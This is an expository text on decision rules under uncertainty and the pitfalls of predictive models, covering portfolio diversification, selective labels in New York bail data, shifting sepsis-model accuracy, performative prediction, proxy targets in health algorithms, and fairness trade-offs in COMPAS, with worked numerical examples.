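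The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its recommendation. Suppose the farmer learns of a crop D, which pays 10 in good rain, 20 in moderate rain and 90 in a drought. The best payoff in a drought is now 90, so B's largest regret rises to 60. A and D each have a largest regret of 90, and C's is still 50. The rule now recommends C instead of B, although both pay what they did before. A defender can reply that the farmer does have more to regret in a drought now that she could have planted D, but that seems a poor reason to switch between two crops whose payoffs haven't changed.

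Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1989, in which the decision-maker uses a range of probabilities, calculates each option's lowest expected value within that range, and chooses the option with the highest of these values. If the chance of drought is anywhere from 5% to 30%, the lowest expected values are 52 for A, 55 for B and 50 for C, so the rule selects B. It also explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn, since the chance of black could be as low as zero while the chance of red is always one-third. However, somebody has to choose the range, and if it is very wide, the rule becomes almost as cautious as maximin.

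### Why simple rules can win when the numbers are poor

Even when probabilities exist, estimates of them can be too inaccurate for optimisation to improve decisions. The best-known example comes from finance. Theory gives a formula for the best division of money among investments, based on their average returns, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 versions of this approach with splitting the money equally. Across seven sets of market data, none of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on returns that were not used to fit the models.

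For 25 investments, the formula needs 350 estimates: 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances between pairs. The equal split is biased towards one answer, but it has no learning error because it needs no estimates. The equal weights that Dawes used to predict student grades have the same advantage.

Average returns are especially hard to estimate. Suppose two independent funds have true average returns of 6% and 5% a year, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference between their ten-year averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 20 / √10, or about 9 points, far larger than the true difference of 1 point. If returns follow a normal distribution, the worse fund will have the better record about 46% of the time after ten years and about 36% of the time after 100 years. An optimiser that treats these averages as exact will put too much money into whichever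 fund was lucky, a problem that also affects optimisation outside finance.

DeMiguel and colleagues used figures typical of the US stock market to calculate how much data the standard formula would need to beat the equal split. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 investments and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. The models in their tests had five or ten years of data.

Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for portfolio theory, told the journalist Jason Zweig that he had simply split his retirement savings equally between shares and bonds to minimise his future regret. Suppose shares will do either 30 percentage points better than bonds or 30 points worse. If he puts a fraction s of his money into shares, his regret is 30 × (1 − s) in the first case and 30 × s in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when s is one-half.

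*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that the study gave the optimisers bad inputs by forecasting a fund's return from its five-year average, which no competent investor would rely on. In the paper's own tests, which used much longer records or rough but plausible assumptions, the optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) add that the study's design led the optimisers to take aggressive positions and trade too much, and that simple strategies which respond to changes in risk can do better than the equal split.

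These replies limit the result. Optimisation can still be worthwhile, but someone has to supply sensible estimates, and their skill at estimating matters more than how sophisticated the formula is.

It is also possible to combine the two approaches. Suppose a fixed guess is off by 3, and an unbiased estimate from limited data has a variance of 16. The guess has a squared error of 9 and the estimate a mean squared error of 16, so the guess is better. But a mixture that gives the estimate a weight of k has a mean squared error of

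(1 − k)² × 9 + k² × 16

which is smallest at k = 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, where it is 5.76. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, applied this idea to portfolios, and their mixtures of equal and optimised weights beat the equal split in most of their tests. In practice nobody knows exactly how far off the fixed guess is, so the best mixture is itself an estimate.

Treating options equally works well only if they are roughly similar or nobody can tell which is better. A hospital that knows one drug works and another does not should not split its budget between them. More data would help identify such differences, but only if the old data still apply. Three thousand months is 250 years, and the calculation assumes that investments behave the same way throughout.

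## How past records mislead a model

A model can learn from thousands of accurate records and still give the wrong probability. The records may leave out people whose outcomes nobody could observe, or they may describe a different hospital or an earlier decade. A model can also make its own records out of date, because people act on its predictions and change what happens next. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve any of these problems.

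### Outcomes that nobody observed

Of 100 defendants with identical records, a judge releases 60, and 12 of them reoffend. She holds the other 40 because of something she noticed in court that the record doesn't include. Half of them would have reoffended if she had let them go. A model trained on the released defendants learns a risk of 12/60, or 20%. The true risk for someone with this record is

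0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict, and here labels exist only for people whom the judge selected for release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the error in symbols. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of reoffending given the record X, but the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means the judge released the defendant.

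A model trained on 60,000 released defendants instead of 60 would still estimate the risk at 20%. Testing it on holdout data would not reveal the error either, because judges also released every holdout defendant whose outcome is known, and 20% is correct for that group. The error appears only when the court applies the estimate to everyone. If the court released all 100 defendants based on that estimate, it would expect 20 to reoffend, but 32 would.

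The size of the error depends on how well the judge's private reasons predict reoffending. If she had picked the 40 by tossing a coin, they would have reoffended at the same rate as the others and the model would be right. If she had held people for looking nervous, and nervous people were safer, the true risk would be below 20%.

The same gap exists wherever a decision determines what anyone can observe later. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for cases an agency chose to investigate.

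### What lenient judges reveal

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around this problem using data from New York City's bail courts on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained their model to predict that. They use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear, which makes their headline figures easy to misread. The working paper (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains the method in detail.

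The judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. For the riskiest 1%, the model predicted a failure rate of 62.6%. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

This suggests that the judges had misread the risk, but they might instead have thought jail so harmful that only an even higher risk would justify it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used differences in leniency. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges who sit in the same courthouse on the same weekday of the same month see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The comparison then has three steps:

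1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known.
2. On paper, detain more of them in order of predicted risk, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Count how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear, and compare this with the stricter judges' actual results.

The calculation only ever moves people from release to detention, so it never needs to know what a jailed defendant would have done.

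The second most lenient group of judges detained defendants at a rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient group, and reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. Detaining people in the model's order would have achieved the same reduction with only 2.8 points of extra detention, or a 20.1% reduction with the full 6.6 points. The stricter judges could have taken all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

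Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a larger change, in which the model ranked every defendant and the court followed its ranking. With the same share of defendants in jail, failures to appear fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have jailed 41.9% fewer people without any increase in failures to appear.

### How far to trust the bail estimates

The comparison between lenient and strict judges requires their defendants to be similar, and the recorded characteristics suggest that they were. It also requires that the lenient judges were no better than the others at noticing dangers that the record misses. Otherwise, the people they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the judges' skill would be mistaken for the model's. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released, and used it to predict the behaviour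 of those whom stricter judges had released. Its predictions of risk would have been too low if the lenient judges had special insight, but they were about right.

The headline figures depend on a stronger assumption, because the full ranking releases some people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption fails in the example of the 100 defendants. The researchers give their own example of how it can fail, in which judges can see a gang tattoo that the record omits and never release anyone who has one.

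They therefore calculated a worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. Even then, the algorithm would reduce failures to appear by about 14% (58.3% of the original reduction) or jailing by about 18.5% (44.2% of the original reduction). Much of the gain remains because most of it came from detaining high-risk people whom the judges had released, and those people's outcomes are on record.

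This is strong evidence that New York's judges ranked defendants poorly by their risk of failing to appear, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a real court, because the simulation assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. Judges may also have cared about things other than court appearances. In the simulation, ranking defendants by this risk also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, but no such check can cover everything a judge might reasonably consider.

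*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) took a more cautious approach to the same courts, testing whether accurate predictions could explain each judge's decisions. It allowed for judges having any private information about defendants and being more lenient towards some groups, such as the young. Accurate predictions still could not explain the decisions of at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk.

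The other judges may also have made mistakes, but the data cannot show that they did. The test also assumes that unrecorded facts affect only the judge's estimate of risk. If a judge is reluctant to jail married defendants and the record omits marital status, her leniency may look like an error in predicting risk.

### The price of filling the gap

Data from a more lenient judge can also narrow the possibilities in the original example. Without any assumptions, the court knows only that between 12 and 52 of the 100 defendants would reoffend, because the 40 it held might all have stayed out of trouble or all have reoffended. Suppose a more lenient judge hears 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 27 reoffend. Only 10 outcomes are missing, so the total must be between 27 and 37. Between 15 and 25 of the 40 people held by the stricter judge would therefore have reoffended, so the model's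 estimate of 20%, or eight people, must be too low.

This method takes no work beyond the analysis, but it requires many decision-makers with comparable cases. Kleinberg and colleagues could use only 56.5% of their sample for it. It also provides no information about defendants whom no judge would release.

Other remedies rely more heavily on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an analyst can sometimes find an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. But to get a single estimate of accuracy, the analyst has to assume that people with the same record have the same risk whether or not anyone observed their outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) instead trains a model partly on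 experts' decisions in cases where the experts consistently agree. This method did best in most of the paper's simulations, but experts can also agree because they share a prejudice, which the model would then learn.

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. A bank can lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and accept some extra defaults. A court would find this harder to defend, because if it released 10 of the 40 defendants, about five would reoffend. A sample of 10 would also give only a rough estimate of the group's reoffending rate.

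Without such a sample, the gap can get worse once a model makes the decisions. If the model scores a group of defendants too low, the court releases them, sees more offences than it expected and can correct the score. But when the score is too high, the court jails the whole group and never sees how many would have offended if released, so it has no outcomes that could reveal the error.

### The same score in a different hospital

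Even a complete set of outcomes would describe only New York's courts between 2008 and 2013. In 2019 the state significantly changed the conditions for setting bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their findings apply to the new system. This kind of difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those where it is used is called a distribution shift.

Sometimes a hospital differs from the one that supplied the training data only in its mix of cases, such as having older patients. The same entry in the record can also mean different things at different hospitals. A missing blood test at one hospital may mean that the doctor thought it unnecessary, while at another it may mean that the laboratory is slow.

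Unusually good evidence on this problem comes from models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Epic Systems, which makes software for managing patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

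Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (Michigan Medicine, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

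The move to a new hospital only partly explains the fall from Epic's figures to 0.63. The researchers also used a different definition of sepsis and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, and a doctor who has just prescribed them does not need an alert. The choice of what to predict was therefore part of the problem. But results also varied widely in tests elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47, worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

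Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version had fixed weights, while the second trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better in all four systems.

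| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC of the new version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and the fourth column shows that a score from one hospital means little at another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer cases and might blame the model. These differences remained even after each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients.

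Because all four had made this adjustment, the study cannot show how the new version would perform without it. Its improved design may also account for part of the gain. Still, the results are a good reason for a hospital to test a model on its own patients before relying on it. Some models do transfer well, such as another sepsis system that Liu, Raji and colleagues mention, which worked at a second location, but a hospital can't know in advance whether the model it has bought will do the same.

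Local adjustment does not remove the burden of false alarms. Staff using the new version would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Models that age

A model can run into the same difficulty even if it stays in one hospital, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four common types of model on 32 data sets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tracked their accuracy on later data. Accuracy fell in 91% of the combinations of model and data set, though this figure does not measure how far it fell. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.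 An annual check could miss an abrupt failure for months.

The sepsis studies add more recent evidence, but they do not isolate the effect of a model's age. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's 2018 model in August 2025. Its weaker results may reflect its original design as much as its age. Measuring the effect of age alone would require following one unchanged model in one hospital for years, using the same definition of sepsis throughout.

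A random holdout sample doesn't show how well a model will work as conditions change, because it comes from the same years as the training data. Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones is better because the test then includes at least some of the change that will affect the model in use. Kleinberg and colleagues did this in one of their checks on the bail model.

The standard remedy is to retrain on recent records, but recent records are scarce. Suppose about 10% of a clinic's patients have a complication, and the true rate rises by one percentage point a year. The clinic estimates next year's rate by averaging the rates from the last k years. Those records are on average (k + 1)/2 years out of date, so the estimate has a downward bias of (k + 1)/2 percentage points. With 100 patients a year, each year's observed rate has a variance of about 9 squared percentage points, and the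 average has a variance of about 9/k.

| Years of records used | Bias squared | Variance with 100 patients a year | Mean squared error with 100 patients | Mean squared error with 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.75 |

The small clinic should use two years of records, although the older year is more misleading, while a clinic with 400 patients a year should use only the latest. Distribution shift therefore harms small institutions more, because they have to choose between old data and too little data. They may be able to borrow cases from larger neighbours, but this brings back the problem of differences between hospitals.

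Retraining also has to wait for outcomes. If a model predicts which 12-year-olds will finish school, no one can check its latest predictions for several years.

### Predictions that change what happens

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection. They point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order these, which can make the patient count as a case of sepsis and the alert count as correct. They found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small, but they note that there is no standard solution to this problem.

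A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) distinguish these from predictions that leave the outcome unchanged. A weather forecast does not affect the weather, and a diagnosis does not alter whether the patient has the disease at that moment, but a prediction of the patient's future health can lead to treatment that changes it.

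Suppose that 40% of a group of pupils would drop out of school without help, and that the school gives more help when it expects more of them to drop out. Each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough help to reduce the real risk by half a point. If the model predicts θ, the share who drop out is

0.40 − 0.5 × θ

A model trained on old records predicts that 40% of students will drop out. The school provides extra help, and only 20% drop out. After retraining on this result, the model predicts 20%, so the school gives less help and 30% drop out. With further retraining, the dropout rate goes to 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settles at about 26.7%. At that point, the school's response to the prediction produces the dropout rate that the model predicted.

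Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a model performatively stable. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a case z. A model θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

In words, no other model would fit the data that θ* produces any better, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

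ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is why that number must be below 1.

In the school example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves with each retraining. If each point of predicted risk reduced the real risk by a whole point, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. The model would predict 40%, the school would help, and nobody would drop out. The retrained model would then predict 0%, the school would stop helping, and 40% would drop out again. This cycle would continue for as long as the school kept retraining the model.

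The theorem is reassuring when people react only mildly to predictions, but it is harder to apply in practice because an organisation rarely knows ε, and the loss of a large neural network lacks the simple bowl shape that the proof requires. Even when retraining converges, the result may not be desirable. In the example, the stable model correctly predicts that 26.7% of pupils will drop out. The first model's prediction was wrong by 20 points, but it led the school to give more help, and only 20% dropped out.

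### Accurate predictions that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's accuracy can even improve as people get worse outcomes. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. A year later, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. A model trained on these records predicts survival rates of 70% and 40%, and the hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy for patients with at least a 50% chance of surviving. But patients with fast-growing tumours benefited most from the treatment, and without it only 10 in 100 survive.

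| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

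A calibration check would at first reveal the problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 10% survive. But if the hospital treats the gap as ordinary ageing of the model and retrains it, the new model will predict 10%. The hospital will continue to withhold treatment, and the model will be well calibrated and performatively stable.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. That goes slightly too far, because a hospital might use it to spare patients a painful treatment that would not have helped them live longer. But the result does overturn the common practice of judging a model by whether it stays well calibrated in use. When a school acts successfully on a prediction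 of 40% dropout, the model looks badly calibrated afterwards because fewer students drop out than it predicted.

Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools shows that accurate predictions can have little effect. It estimates each pupil's risk of not graduating so that schools can help those at highest risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its use in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They found that it ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate its effect on graduation, they compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk warning, who were almost identical apart from the label. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data could not rule out no effect.

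The study also argues that schools could have directed help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts. If at-risk pupils are concentrated in a few schools that lack resources, the state can find most of them without scoring anyone individually, and spend the money on helping them.

To avoid the radiotherapy mistake, a hospital needs two predictions for each patient, one with treatment and one without. These would be 40% and 10% for the fast-growing tumours, and perhaps 70% and 65% for the slow-growing ones, so the patients with fast-growing tumours, who lost their treatment, should have had priority. But the hospital cannot get the second figure from its old records if every patient received radiotherapy. Someone has to run a trial in which some patients go without it, or find past patients who went untreated for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

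A trial can also test a prediction and the response to it together. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that in one such trial, at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme called MAAPS raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial took six years, and students in the comparison group did not get the programme during that time.

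## Turning aims and values into a target

A university that wants more of its students to graduate can count how many do, but a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has no such simple count, because illness takes many forms. Before training a model, someone has to choose a target, which is a quantity in the records that seems close enough to the aim. A target that stands in for something else the decision-maker cares about is also a proxy. If the model predicts the wrong thing, having complete and recent records will not fix it.

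### From an aim to a number

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems have to choose whom to enrol. Turning a programme's aim into a score for selecting patients takes several decisions, and each can lose part of that aim.

| Choice | What programmes commonly do | What this can lose |
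|---|---|---|
| Whom to help | Assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most | Patients with lesser needs who would respond well |
| What to measure | Use the cost of care in place of need | Illness that nobody treated |
| Over what period | Count costs in the coming year | Harm that appears later |
| How to use the score | Give priority to the highest scores | Anything else that doctors and patients value |

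These choices are defensible because insurers record costs precisely, sicker patients cost more on average, and saving money is one of the programmes' purposes.

### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for choosing these patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely see, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

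Obermeyer and colleagues looked for bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

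When the researchers compared costs in the same way, the gap almost disappeared. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. So the algorithm predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care Black patients receive. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem.

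To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the calculation used the health that patients turned out to have, which isn't available when an algorithm makes its predictions. For a more realistic estimate of what a hospital could achieve, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients in the holdout data whom each model scored highest.

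| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ little on the usual measures of accuracy, but the last one selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first.

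Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients based on predicted chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index of predicted health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training method, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

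The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so if Black patients get less care, the count probably understates their needs too. In that case the study would have underestimated the bias.

### When more information makes a proxy worse

When the proxy is bad, extra inputs can also do harm, contrary to the usual assumption. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains this with arrests, a common proxy for crime. Suppose that police in one district make an arrest for half of all offences, and police in another for a quarter. Two men, one from each district, were each arrested twice last year. In both districts, men like them commit an average of six offences a year, and a person's number of offences tends to move halfway towards this average from one year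 to the next.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences this year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests this year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses the district as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, although he is likely to commit fewer crimes. Without that input, the model will give both men the same score, which is also wrong about crime but doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

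Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input improves predictions of the real outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the input is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the real outcome in the other. They also trained two models to predict costs from a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic facts. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and enrolled more Black patients.

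If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more information still generally helps. A model's builders cannot determine whether the difference is only noise from data on the proxy alone, so they have to understand how the records came about.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Even a perfect measure of need may not identify the patients who would gain most from help. Suppose a care programme has one place left. Ann has a 60% chance of an emergency admission next year, which the programme would reduce to 57%. Ben has a 30% chance, which it would reduce to 15%. Perhaps Ann has an advanced disease that extra appointments can't change, while Ben often forgets his tablets. If the hospital chose by predicted risk, it would give the place to Ann. Over 100 such pairs, choosing patients like Ann would prevent about three admissions, while choosing patients like Ben would prevent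 about 15.

The benefit for people with record x is

τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with record x

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Old records usually contain plenty of people who received no help, so organisations can predict Y(0) and often settle for that. The benefit is harder to estimate and, as with radiotherapy, may require a randomised trial.

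Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analyzed two such trials, covering more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should remind if it could not remind them all. Starting with those least likely to apply did very badly. Starting with students who had a middling chance of applying worked best, and reminding half of the students in the best order would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

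A small push can easily produce this pattern. If a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by 1.5, it raises a 5% chance to about 7%, a 50% chance to 60% and a 95% chance to about 97%. A model that made this simple assumption did considerably better than a more flexible one, because individual benefits were hard to estimate even with so many students.

In medicine too, choosing patients by expected benefit rather than by risk can make a large difference. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an analysis of a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. The treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points among patients with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the usual sign of high risk, and by 9.36 points among patients who a model predicted would benefit. These results come from a later analysis of one trial, so they need confirmation in new patients.

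Targeting by benefit does not always work so well. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tested it against targeting by risk on five datasets and found no consistent relationship between risk and benefit. When the models had to predict benefits from people's recorded characteristics, targeting by benefit had mixed results at best. In an idealised test that ranked people using their actual outcomes, it did at least as well as targeting by risk on every dataset, even with considerable bias in the estimates.

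A hospital may still reasonably want to help Ann because she is worse off. But to justify giving her the place, it would have to value each percentage point of reduced risk for her at least five times as much as one for Ben.

### What the target leaves out

Economists use the term "omitted payoffs" for things that a decision-maker values but the target leaves out. One of the first problems that researchers tried to solve by optimisation was finding the cheapest diet that would keep an American healthy during the Great Depression. According to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a review of Recht's book on the history of such methods, the answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. The diet met the researchers' requirements, which did not include whether anyone would want to eat it every day. They could have added a requirement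 for variety, but somebody would have had to decide how much variety was worth paying for.

Omitted payoffs also make it hard to tell mistakes from values. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who has a 30% risk of missing court and jails another who has a 20% risk. If court appearances are all that matters, this is a mistake. But perhaps the first defendant is a single parent and would lose custody of a child. Let L be the loss from a missed hearing, and let J₁ and J₂ be the harm that jail would do to the two defendants. Releasing the first makes sense if J₁ is at least 0.3 × L, and jailing the second makes sense if J₂ is at most 0.2 × L. Both can be true only if

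J₁ / J₂ ≥ 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5

Jail could plausibly do a single parent one and a half times as much harm as the other defendant. But if their risks of missing a hearing were 60% and 5%, jail would have to do the parent at least 12 times as much harm, and the judge more likely made a mistake. An analyst can make this calculation without knowing what the judge was thinking, although it assumes that a missed hearing is equally bad in both cases.

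### Fairness conditions that conflict

Adding the missing values to the target does not always solve the problem, because some of them are mathematically incompatible. The best-known example is COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

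Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how both claims can be true. For any group,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision, here the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk.
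- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program rates high-risk.

An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows where the equation comes from. The groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (70%) | 350 | 140 |
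| Everyone rated high-risk (previous row divided by 0.7) | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |

A person in the first group who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as such a person in the second group. The program could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.075 and keep PPV at 0.7, but it would then identify only 17.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 70%.

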